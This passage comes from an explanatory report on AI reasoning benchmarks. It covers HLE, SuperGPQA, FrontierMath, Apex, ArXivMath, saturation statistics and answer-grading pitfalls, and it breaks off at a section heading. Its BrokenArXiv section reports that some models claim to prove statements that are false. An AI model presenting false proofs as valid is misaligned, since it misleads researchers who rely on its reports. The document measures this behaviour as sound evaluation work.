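Scores rose quickly after the launch. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's deep research, an agent that gathers information and works on a question for five to 30 minutes, scored 26.6%, nearly three times the roughly 9% scored by o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The comparison was uneven because an agent that searches the web can look up facts instead of relying on what the model learned in training. The public set also still contained the questions that the organisers later removed because they were easy to search for. GPT-5 later scored 25.3% in the organisers' own evaluation.

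At the launch, the HLE team thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. The highest score was still 48.4% as of February 12, 2026, achieved by Gemini 3 Deep Think, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. In August, Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* with a pass@1 score of 55.5% on the 2,158 questions without images. The entry also lists Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback, presumably for questions that Fable 5's safeguards block, so a few of the answers may come from Opus 4.8.

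Tools add several points to HLE scores. Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to hugobowne's notes on the benchmark, *Humanity's Last Exam*. With tools, the model could search the web, open pages, run code and use up to three million tokens per question. The testers blocked sites known to discuss HLE and marked an answer wrong if the model had taken it from one. In October 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro reached 70.0% with tools, the highest score on LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* list.

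Scores with and without tools measure different things. Without tools, the model must rely on what it learned in training, and on a set with so many specialised facts this can matter more than how well it reasons. With tools, the score depends partly on how well the model searches and on which pages the testers block. The model can also run code to do calculations that would otherwise take thousands of tokens, which should help on a set that is 41% mathematics.

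A human baseline for HLE is hard to define, because nobody is an expert in more than a few of its subjects. Live Science reports that human experts score around 90% in their own fields. That figure looks high given the audit, in which experts disagreed with about one in seven reference answers.

### Wider and harder sets

GPQA covers only three sciences, so it doesn't test knowledge of fields such as agriculture or law. *SuperGPQA* covers 285 graduate-level subfields, with at least 50 questions in each and 26,529 in total. Experts chose the source questions, preferably textbook problems with worked solutions, and students rewrote them as multiple-choice questions with nearly ten options on average. When the benchmark was released, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score, 61.82%. Science, engineering and medicine supply 77% of the questions, so coverage is less even than the number of subfields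 suggests.

CritPt is much narrower, with 71 PhD-level research problems in physics, each with several parts. The problems were unpublished, so worked solutions could not have been in a model's training data, and Artificial Analysis lists the solutions among the held-out data in its index. At the start of 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 11.6%, and several models solved none of the problems. A revised version has 70 problems and allows models to run code without internet access.

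SuperGPQA has 26,529 questions, so chance has little effect on the overall score, but a model may have read many of the source textbooks. CritPt reduces that risk by using new problems, but it has so few that each is worth 1.4 percentage points.

### Knowledge or reasoning

Companies often present GPQA as a test of reasoning. From the New World argues that GPQA's design makes this evidently false. The non-experts were intelligent, motivated and trained in research, and presumably reasoned about as well as the experts, but they scored only 34%. They lacked training in the field, so GPQA must be testing highly specific expertise.

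Majority voting helped o1 much less on GPQA Diamond than on AIME, which gives some support to this view. Voting can't supply a fact the model never learned, and a model that has learned something false may give the same wrong answer every time.

The non-experts' failure can also support the opposite conclusion, that the questions test reasoning. They had the web and more than half an hour, which is usually enough to find a single fact. If they still couldn't answer, the question probably required combining or applying facts in a way they could not look up. Rein's NYU post describes GPQA as a measure of both knowledge and reasoning. In a comment under the newsletter's article, a reader with a doctorate in organic chemistry wrote that most organic chemists would not have reached the answer to question 16 without writing out all the variants of the product, and perhaps not even then.

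The example that Vals AI prints with its prompt shows how closely the two are connected. Two quantum states have lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the solver must choose which of four energy differences would let an observer tell them apart clearly. This requires knowing that a short-lived state has no sharply defined energy. The uncertainty in its energy is about ħ/τ, where τ is the lifetime and ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds. This gives about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts for the first state and a tenth of that for the second. The difference must be larger than both, and the only option that is large enough is 10⁻⁴ electronvolts. Someone who knows the relation needs a minute of arithmetic, while someone who doesn't could find it online, but only after realising that the lifetimes affect how precisely the energies are defined.

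A more direct test is to run the same model with extended reasoning switched on and off. Its knowledge should be much the same in both cases, so most of the difference should come from the reasoning. These are scores on GPQA Diamond from Vals AI, in per cent:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 62.12 | 85.35 | +23.23 |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super | 47.73 | 62.37 | +14.64 |
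| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.42 | 75.25 | +7.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.55 | 85.86 | +6.31 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.26 | 80.30 | +4.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (September 2025) | 81.57 | 76.52 | −5.05 |

Reasoning helped in every case except Gemini 2.5 Flash. That model used about 6,300 tokens per question in both settings, so the switch may have had no real effect. The differences probably understate the value of reasoning, because Vals AI prompts models to work step by step even when extended reasoning is off. *SuperGPQA* shows a similar effect on its own questions, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 47.40%, more than 14 points below its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1.

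Switching on long reasoning raised the scores of small Qwen3 models on recent mathematics contests by nearly 38 points. The gains on GPQA are mostly much smaller, although they were measured on different models, some of which had less room to improve. A model that scores higher than another on GPQA may know more, reason better or both, and the score alone doesn't show which. Two test-time methods applied to the same model start from the same knowledge, so a real difference between their scores must come from how well they use it, unless one of them can also search the web.

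## Building harder question sets as scores near the maximum

The leading models answer nearly every question in AIME, HMMT and GPQA Diamond correctly, so these benchmarks can no longer rank them. This state, called saturation, begins before scores reach 100%, because the differences between their scores become smaller than chance variation. Benchmark designers have responded with harder questions, questions that models have already failed, questions from new research papers and, most recently, problems that nobody had solved.

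### Why differences disappear near the top

Suppose a test-time method corrects half of a model's wrong answers and spoils none of the right ones. On a contest with 30 questions and four attempts at each, every score comes from 120 answers. If the scores before and after are p₁ and p₂, and each comes from n independent answers, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ).

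This is the typical size of the chance error in the measured gain. The table shows the same method applied to three models. The last column shows how many answers each score would need to be based on for the gain to be twice its standard error, a common minimum for taking a difference seriously.

| Score before | Score after | Gain (points) | Standard error (points) | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
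| 60% | 80% | 20 | 5.8 | 40 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 | 3.4 | 220 |
| 97% | 98.5% | 1.5 | 1.9 | 780 |

The standard error falls as scores rise, but the gain falls faster. At 60%, the improvement is obvious from a single contest. At 97%, it is smaller than the typical difference between two runs of the unchanged model, and detecting it would take 26 attempts at each of the 30 questions. The effective maximum may also be below 100%. If one of the 30 reference answers is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 96.7% and has no room to improve.

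*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated. For example, a set on which every model scores about 5% is stagnated, and it may start to separate models again when a new kind of model appears.

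A study of 60 text benchmarks measured how tightly the leading models cluster. It divided the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models by the gap's standard error to get a ratio R, then computed an index e^(−R²), which is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Twenty-nine of the benchmarks scored 0.7 or more, which the study classes as high or very high saturation. Benchmarks with larger test sets tended to be less saturated, while keeping the test questions private made little difference. The finding about private questions is weaker because only eight of the 60 benchmarks were private.

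The count of 29 depends on a choice in the formula. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, the index replaces the number of questions, n, with its square root, which makes the noise look much larger than it is. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, the five highest scores in OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* range from 93.7% to 96.0%. The index for these scores is 0.93 with the square root and 0.34 with n itself, which would count only as moderate saturation. Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice and found that the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% stayed in the same category. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

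### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath in November 2024 to give mathematics benchmarks more room at the top. More than 60 mathematicians contributed original, unpublished problems, and the leading models at first solved fewer than 2% of them, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). The problems come in four tiers:

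- Tier 1 is roughly at the level of hard undergraduate or olympiad problems, but may require more advanced tools.
- Tier 2 is at graduate level.
- Tier 3 resembles the exploratory problems that a student meets early in a PhD.
- Tier 4, added in 2025, is research-level. Most of its authors are professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each spent some weeks on a small research project and condensed the result into one problem with a checkable answer.

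A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The current version, corrected in June 2026, has 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4. Twelve of these are public examples. Published scores normally use the other 326, which Epoch AI keeps off the web so that models can't find the answers there or learn them in training.

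A model submits its answer as a short Python function, answer(), that takes no input and returns the result within 30 seconds. The result is often an integer but can also be a symbolic expression or another Python object. This format lets problem writers ask for answers too large or complicated to guess. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* mentions one public problem whose answer, as the problem then stood, was 281,718,171,540. A model that knew only that the answer had twelve digits would have almost no chance of guessing it.

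While working, the model can run Python code any number of times, for up to 30 seconds each time, with libraries for algebra, number theory and graphs. It can test a conjecture on small cases or carry out a calculation too long to write out. Each attempt is limited to one million tokens, including both what the model reads and what it writes. If the model reaches 660,000 tokens, it must submit an answer in its next message. Without this rule, a model still working at the limit would score zero even if it already had a good candidate answer. Epoch AI increased the token budget tenfold in November 2025 because models were running out increasingly often, but it reran only some recent models, so some older scores reflect the smaller budget.

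A problem may have a shortcut even if nobody can guess its answer. 量子位 reports that when Tier 4 came out, models had together solved only three of its problems, and those solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but not properly justified. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes how GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. A solution found this way is weaker evidence that the model could have done the work itself.

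#### What OpenAI can see

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it. According to Epoch AI, for the first version OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, it had 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions. No other developer had this access, so when an OpenAI model scores well, readers may suspect that the company used the problems to train the model or to choose between versions of it.

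GPT-5.4 Pro's results on shared and held-out problems show no clear advantage from OpenAI's access to solutions. On Tiers 1–3, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the shared problems and 55% of the held-out ones. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the results can't rule out a small advantage, since only 20 Tier 4 problems were held out.

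#### Scores on Tier 4

Tier 4 scores rose from about 5% for the best model in July 2025 to nearly 100% in September 2026. The table shows selected results. Epoch AI ran the evaluations for the first three and reports them in *FrontierMath Tier 4* and the pages on version 1 and GPT-5.4. The others come from the launch post for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
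| GPT-5 Pro | 1 | 13% | Epoch AI |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 19% | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 38% | Epoch AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 | 73.2% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 83.0% | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | 2 | 87.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 97.6% | OpenAI |

Part of the jump in scores between versions must come from the corrections, since a model can't score on a problem with a wrong reference answer. Technical faults also affect scores noticeably in a set this small. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19%, with three of the 48 problems marked wrong only because the service running the model kept failing. Those three problems are worth about six percentage points.

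The near-perfect score needs some care. 量子位 reported on September 12 that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last unsolved problem in Tier 4 and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. "Every problem solved" is a cumulative result over many models and attempts. Astra's own 97.6% matches 40 correct answers on the 41 private problems. The article gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 90.2%, compared with 87.8% in OpenAI's table, a difference of one problem. In Epoch AI's *AI in math*, an entry from September gives Astra a record 170 on an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks. This fits a very high Tier 4 score but doesn't confirm the exact figure. (For an older model, o3, the two organisations' FrontierMath scores differed considerably.)

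OpenAI's access cannot explain most of Astra's result. Epoch AI held out 20 Tier 4 problems in the first version, and the revision removed seven from the whole tier. If the terms stayed the same, at least 13 of the 41 private problems were new to OpenAI, and Astra missed at most one of them.

Few people expected models to solve the tier's problems so quickly. 量子位 notes that Epoch AI once suggested on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades. As recently as October 2025, models had solved 57% of FrontierMath's problems at least once, and Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that month that further attempts would keep the total below 70%. Epoch AI used 32 runs of GPT-5 to find out which problems it could ever solve, reasoning that a model's occasional successes indicate what the next models will do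 reliably.

### Apex and selection by failure

Writing hundreds of research-level problems is expensive. A cheaper way to get a hard set is to test models on existing problems and keep the ones they fail. In August 2025 the MathArena team did this with problems from that year's major high-school contests. The 12 problems that none of the tested models solved became Apex, and another 48 that at least one model failed became the Apex Shortlist.

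Humanity's Last Exam filtered its questions in a similar way, which partly explains its low scores at launch. Apex takes the method further by selecting contest problems solely because models failed to solve them. The effect on the score depends on how many attempts must fail before a problem is included. For example, a model might have a 90% chance of solving each of 150 contest problems, a 30% chance on each of another 30 and no chance on a further 20. Its overall pass@1 on the 200 problems would be 72%.

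If the team gives the model one attempt at each problem, it will fail about 56: 15 easy ones, 21 uncertain ones and all 20 impossible ones. The model's initial score on these 56 is zero because the set contains only problems it failed, but in a fresh run it would solve about 20 of them, or 35%. If the team instead keeps only the problems that the model fails four times in a row, about 27 remain, seven of them from the uncertain group, and the model would score about 8% in a fresh run. More attempts make the selection more reliable, but the model will still score above zero on a rerun as long as it can occasionally solve some of the remaining problems.

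Epoch AI's runs of GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4 show the effect with real problems. The model solved six of the 48 problems through the web app and six through Epoch AI's own software, but not the same six. Together the runs solved eight, as Epoch AI reports, so each run solved two problems that the other had missed. A benchmark made from the 42 failures of the first run would have given GPT-5 Pro a score of zero, and the second run would have raised it to 4.8%. (The two setups were not identical, which may account for some of the difference.)

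Apex therefore understates the performance of the models used to select its problems, compared both with their own future runs and with models that were not part of the selection. An outside model that is no better overall can still solve Apex problems that happen to suit it, while any problem that suited a tested model was excluded. The selection scores also could not rank the tested models, because all of them scored zero, which is stagnation as Akhtar and colleagues define it.

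The same mechanism can produce a false gain for a test-time method. Suppose researchers collect the 56 problems that their model failed in a single run, ask it to revise its answers and find that it now solves 20. Running the model again without asking for revisions would also have solved about 20. The comparison is fair only if the baseline is also rerun on the selected problems, with the same amount of compute.

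Apex was too hard for models for less than a year. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that by May 2026 the best scores were 80% on Apex and 94% on the Shortlist. Apex has only 12 problems, so each is worth more than eight percentage points. It can show that models have improved, but it measures small differences poorly.

### Questions from new research papers

ArXivMath, another MathArena benchmark, takes its questions from recent mathematics papers, which avoids both the cost of commissioning problems and the side effects of selecting questions that models fail. The version in *Beyond Benchmarks* has 103 questions from January to April 2026. A language model reads a new paper's abstract and turns the main result into a question with a definite answer, such as a number or a formula. The model then checks repeatedly that the question is clear and complete, that earlier work doesn't already give the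 answer, and that the paper's authors have relevant expertise. A team member reviews the remaining questions.

New papers keep appearing, so the team can add a new batch of questions every month. Models must work without tools, because a web search would find the paper. Each reference answer depends on a very recent result, which few people may have checked. GPT-5.5 solved 74.1% of the questions, which leaves more room for improvement than AIME but not much for a benchmark based on current research.

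BrokenArXiv uses the same papers to test whether a model will claim to prove a false statement, which final-answer questions don't test. The team takes a statement from an abstract and changes it so that it must be false if the original is true, for example by reversing an implication or restating a conjecture that the paper disproves. The team then asks the model to prove the altered statement. The model fails if it claims to have a proof, and passes if it says that the statement is false or that it can't prove it. A second language model marks the responses, which is fairly easy because it only has to decide whether each one attempts a proof.

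The two benchmarks give quite different pictures of the same models (scores in per cent):

| Model | ArXivMath | BrokenArXiv |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.1 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 66.4 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 59.8 | 14.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0 | 4.5 |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview are almost level on ArXivMath, but GPT-5.4 rejected more than twice as many false statements on BrokenArXiv. The BrokenArXiv result is more useful to a researcher who wants help with a proof. However, a high score on BrokenArXiv is meaningful only if the model also does well on questions that have an answer, because all 87 of the benchmark's statements are false and a model that refused to prove anything would score 100%.

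### Problems that nobody had solved

If models can match experts on research questions with known answers, one remaining option is to use unsolved questions. Epoch AI started FrontierMath: Open Problems in January 2026 with problems that professional mathematicians had seriously tried and failed to solve. The solutions must be hard to find but easy for a program to check, and each contributor writes the checking program for their own problem. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that two users, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, obtained the first solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, to a problem in the category "Moderately Interesting". In Epoch AI's own tests afterward, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all solved it at least some of the time.

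In September, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a larger set, made up of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a catalogue of 1,217 Erdős problems. Some attracted little attention and turned out to be easy, so a headline about AI solving "an Erdős problem" is little evidence of difficulty. For the benchmark, Bloom chose the problems that seemed hardest and most interesting from the 652 that were still open. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five of this calibre.

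The model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt at each problem, with limits of 72 hours and $300. It has no internet access but can consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The 68 statements cover 65 numbered problems. Three of the statements concern the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance one share a colour, with one statement for each possible value. Proving any of the three would settle the other two, so a single proof could raise a model's score by more than four percentage points.

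In the official run, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. It disproved one conjecture with a counterexample for $218 and proved another for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, larger budgets and different software. Across all attempts, it solved five problems at least once. It succeeded every time on the two from the official run, in two of four attempts on a third problem, and in one of three on each of the others. The total cost was more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. The extra attempts were too unsystematic to give a reliable estimate of how the number of solutions grows with spending.

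In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain why they wanted a benchmark when companies were already announcing solutions to open problems. Companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate. Their announcements often omit the cost, the number of attempts and how much human mathematicians helped. A fixed list of problems with a fixed budget solves these difficulties and lets readers compare models.

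Requiring proofs in Lean makes the marking reliable, but formalising a proof can take more work than finding it. OpenAI's solution to the unit distance conjecture, another Erdős problem, took 18 pages of ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because the Lean library lacked a deep result that the proof used. A score of zero on FrontierMath Erdős could mean that a model found no proof, or that it found the right idea but could not formalise it for $300.

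By October 29, 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Future models may learn these solutions in training. To address this, Epoch AI drops any problem solved before a model's training data ends and compares all models on the remaining problems. This keeps the comparison fair, but the set becomes smaller, and presumably harder, each time problems are dropped.

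### Which parts of the old recipe to give up

In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026), Greg Burnham, who leads the organization's benchmarking team, argued that the usual way of building a reasoning benchmark was obsolete. He lists four conditions that such benchmarks meet: the tasks use only text, they take an expert no more than several hours, they are easy to grade, and human experts still beat AI on them. He thinks tasks that meet all four are too hard to find, and recommends dropping at least one condition.

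Adding images is the easiest change. Burnham's colleagues laid out the parts of an IKEA product, labelled them and asked models to find the step in the manual that first used each part. The best models got about 40% right. Longer tasks could include a series of card games, in which a player has to learn from earlier games, or a large software project. Benchmarks without easy grading would have to rely on people who already judge such work. For example, the official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same rules as the contestants'. Benchmarks could also set tasks beyond current human ability, such as the unsolved problems, or optimisation tasks, in which a model can keep improving on the best human result.

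According to the article, reasoning benchmarks can still be useful. Models still fail at many practical tasks, and a test of the whole task often can't show why. Poor reasoning is one possible cause, and a benchmark that isolates reasoning can help to confirm or exclude it. Burnham goes further in Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, arguing that even a benchmark that models saturate on the day of its release is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. He also notes that GPQA, which came out before reasoning models existed, took about two years to saturate.

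Burnham's argument applies mainly to the strongest models. Short-answer questions still work for a 4B model that scores 37% on recent contests, and research on test-time methods depends on them more than his article suggests. Majority voting needs short answers that a program can match and count, so it can't choose among ten different essays or proofs. Repeated sampling also becomes very expensive on long tasks. At $300 an attempt, sampling 64 attempts at each of the 68 Erdős problems would cost up to $1.3 million for one model.

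## Marking the answers: multiple choice, exact answers and proofs

A grader can mark a GPQA question by reading one letter and an AIME question by comparing two integers. Comparing HMMT answers may take some algebra, and grading an olympiad proof requires someone who can follow several pages of argument. Each format has its own marking errors, and some of these errors are larger than the gains that researchers report for test-time methods.

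### Guessing and partial knowledge

A model that knows nothing gets about 25% on four-option questions, so 25% on GPQA is as poor a result as zero on AIME. The usual correction assumes that a model knows a share K of the answers and guesses the rest at random. With k options per question, its accuracy A is

A = K + (1 − K) / k,

and solving for K gives

K = (kA − 1) / (k − 1).

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) uses this formula to put benchmarks with four and ten options on one scale. On GPQA, it converts the non-experts' 34% to 12% and the experts' 65% to 53%. It never changes the order of models on a single benchmark, so it matters mainly for comparisons between formats.

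The formula treats knowledge as all or nothing. A solver who can always rule out two of the four options, but has to guess between the other two, scores about 50%. The formula converts that score to knowing a third of the answers, although the solver knows none of them. Some questions can be answered by elimination alone. In Vals AI's example about two short-lived quantum states, the solver only has to reject the three energy differences that are too small. Without the options, that question would have no single answer, because any sufficiently large difference would be correct.

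*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tests a scoring rule that gives credit for partial knowledge. The model lists options to eliminate and earns one point for each, but it gets nothing if the list includes the right answer. With four options, a model that can rule out two earns two points out of three by stopping there. Guessing between the last two would earn three points half the time, an average of 1.5, so the rule rewards admitting uncertainty. It doesn't remove the guessing floor, because eliminating two options at random still averages one point out of three.

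### Clues in the options

The options can also contain clues, for example when the right one is the odd one out. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. On questions it had not been trained on, it reached 39% on MMLU, a four-option set covering 57 subjects. On two sets where guessing gives 10%, it reached 41% (MMLU-Pro) and 34% (SuperGPQA). Language models helped to make both sets, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that model-written options contain more clues. GPQA's makers took explicit measures against such clues. The experiment shows that the clues exist, but a model that can see the question may not use them.

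Raman and colleagues gave 27 models only the options, with no special training. Reasoning models did better than the others, and the best, Qwen3-32B, scored 13 points above chance. But more reasoning does not always help. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) used 400 legal questions that had already passed a filter against this shortcut. GPT-5.6 answered 52% of them correctly from the options alone, while DeepSeek-R1 scored at chance despite writing an average of 1,363 tokens per question. Prompting a Claude Sonnet model to reason at length raised its score from 34% to 39%, a difference that could be noise.

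Options have a much larger effect when the model can also see the question. In tests by Raman and colleagues, models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they had to produce the answer themselves. Working out an approximate answer and picking the nearest option accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them. These figures pool many benchmarks, so they don't show how large the effect is on GPQA.

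The same study replaced one option in each question with a statement that no other option was correct. This statement was the right answer in a quarter of the questions. Most models' scores fell by 2 to 15 points, which suggests that they had relied partly on the right answer being on the list. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 chose the statement only 58% of the time when it was correct. However, the statement itself appears to have made reasoning models suspect a trick question, since they chose it 56% of the time when they saw only the options.

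A cleaner approach is to show the model the options only after it has reasoned about the question. Multiple-choice scores obtained this way remained a good indicator of how well models answered in free text. Most published GPQA scores, however, come from prompts that show the options from the start. A method that makes a model reason longer on GPQA may therefore improve its scientific reasoning, its ability to eliminate wrong options, or both.

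### The order of the options

Some models tend to choose a particular letter. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) describes a question that asks which type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. Phi-3-mini, a small model, answered A in all four arrangements of the options, so it was right only when "heat" came first. In the other three arrangements, it still gave "heat" between 32% and 44% of the probability, and the option at A received the rest.

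The GPQA Diamond dataset doesn't fix the order of its answer options, so each evaluator has to choose an order. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) varied the order and the position of the right answer for several reasoning models. Most of the changes in score were larger than five points, and the models did best when the right answer always came first. Two laboratories could report different scores for the same model just because they ordered the options differently.

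Option order seems to affect stronger models less. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options in 1,037 questions from a law school admission test. The results of leading models changed on 0.5–6.2% of the questions, compared with 25–30% for small models. The small models gained about as many correct answers as they lost, so their average scores barely changed. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study of four models in which position bias was detectable only at accuracies between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, a model makes too few mistakes for a preference to show. Option order is therefore unlikely to matter much for a model that scores 96% on GPQA, but it can matter for the weaker models that researchers use to test new methods.

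Shuffling the options keeps the right answer from appearing too often in a favoured position. Researchers comparing two methods should use the same shuffled order for both, or the difference in scores will include the effect of the order.

### GPQA without the options

Two studies have asked models to answer GPQA Diamond questions in their own words. Chandak and colleagues first had two people check which questions still made sense without the options and had only one correct answer. On the 126 questions that passed, accuracy fell by more than 20% across the models, and the best scored 60%. The ranking also changed, with Llama 4 Scout and WizardLM 2 dropping sharply and several of OpenAI's smaller models moving up.

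Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, repeated the comparison with newer models. For the 11 models that took both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the best model's fell from 91% to 77%. A panel of five language models marked the free answers by majority vote, and no judge marked its own answers. Chen does not mention checking for questions that depend on their options, so part of the fall may come from questions that no longer had a single answer.

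Of the 79 questions for which Chen had complete free-answer results, 10 received no correct answer from any of the 18 models, whereas in multiple-choice form almost every question received at least one. Guessing explains much of this contrast. If 18 models guess independently among four options, the probability that at least one of them is right is 1 − 0.75¹⁸, or 99.4%. Guessing inflates pass@k on multiple-choice sets in the same way, because a single model gets repeated attempts. The number of free-answer questions that every model failed also depends heavily on the marking. It was 19 when all the judges had to approve an answer and only three when one judge's approval was enough.

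Both studies suggest that GPQA is less saturated than its multiple-choice scores imply. But the free-answer version lacks the original's main advantage, which is that anyone can mark the answers.

### Finding the answer in a response

A grader has to find even a one-letter answer in a response that may be thousands of words long. An early version of Chen's grader took the first letter it found. Replacing it with a more careful one changed Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy by 26 points, and the average change across the models was five points.

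Nordfors (2026), in *The Metanym Game*, ran twelve models on GPQA Diamond to check a new benchmark against it. Each model was prompted to end with a line containing "Answer:" and a letter. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.8% under the original extraction rule, which also accepted some less explicit answers. In an audit based only on explicit final statements, its score fell to 77.3%, a loss of seven answers out of 198. GPT-4.1 mini lost three percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.5, while the other nine models lost nothing. A stricter rule can change the ranking of two equally knowledgeable models that format their answers differently.

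Token limits can lower scores far more. Nordfors's first run limited responses to 2,048 tokens, and 103 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 198 responses contained no readable answer. The model got 82 questions right, or 41%. Nordfors then raised the limit to 8,192 tokens and repeated only the questions without a readable answer, which brought the score to 80.8%.

Missing answers can also make a new method look better than it is. *D-COT* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B to reason more briefly, which raised its GPQA Diamond score from 43.0% to 52.8%. The grader could not extract an answer from 31% of the model's responses before training, compared with 4% afterwards. The paper also reports scores that credit each missing answer with the 25% expected from guessing, which reduces the gain from ten points to three. Among responses that did contain an answer, the original model was right 62% of the time and the trained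 one 55%. The original model may have left out mostly the harder questions, so this doesn't mean that training made it worse. Finishing more answers helps users, but listing missing answers separately lets readers distinguish that improvement from better knowledge of science.

### Checking exact answers

For answers such as fractions and roots, the grader must decide whether two expressions are equal. MathArena's program does this with SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and can handle fractions, lists and roots. For example, the reference answer to an HMMT problem about the height of a cone is 1/2 + √93/6. If a model writes (3 + √93)/6 instead, a program can confirm that the two are equal by checking that their difference simplifies to zero.

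Decimal answers need a rule about rounding. Raman and colleagues round the reference answer to as many significant figures as the model gives. If the reference answer is π, this accepts 3.1 and 3.142 but rejects 3.141, because π to four significant figures is 3.142.

A simple grading program may accept "4" and reject "$4.00", according to Stanford AI Lab. Its researchers checked how a widely used leaderboard had scored 100 GSM8K questions and found about 30 of the questions to be invalid. In 93% of those cases, the grading was at fault, not the question or the reference answer. After they revised the benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place.

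To catch such errors, MathArena has a person settle every disagreement between the program and a second model. Balunovic and colleagues' review software also flags suspiciously short responses, which a token limit may have cut off, and responses whose working contains the right answer but from which the program failed to extract it. Review by hand is practical for a contest with 120 answers per model, but on a set with thousands of questions, most teams rely on one automatic judge.

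How well a model judges depends greatly on whether it can see the reference answer. Chandak and colleagues tested this on hard problems from MATH, using Scott's π to measure agreement with a reliable program. If Pₒ is the observed share of matching verdicts and Pₑ the share expected by chance,

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the reference answer, better than the far larger model without it. Comparing two answers is easy, but a judge with no reference answer has to work out whether the solution is right. On GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, more than 80% of the errors that leading models made as judges without a reference answer were wrong answers that they accepted.

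A model may be excellent at grading benchmark answers against a reference answer but much weaker at choosing among its own attempts in a test-time method, where it doesn't have the reference answer.

### One set of problems, two judges

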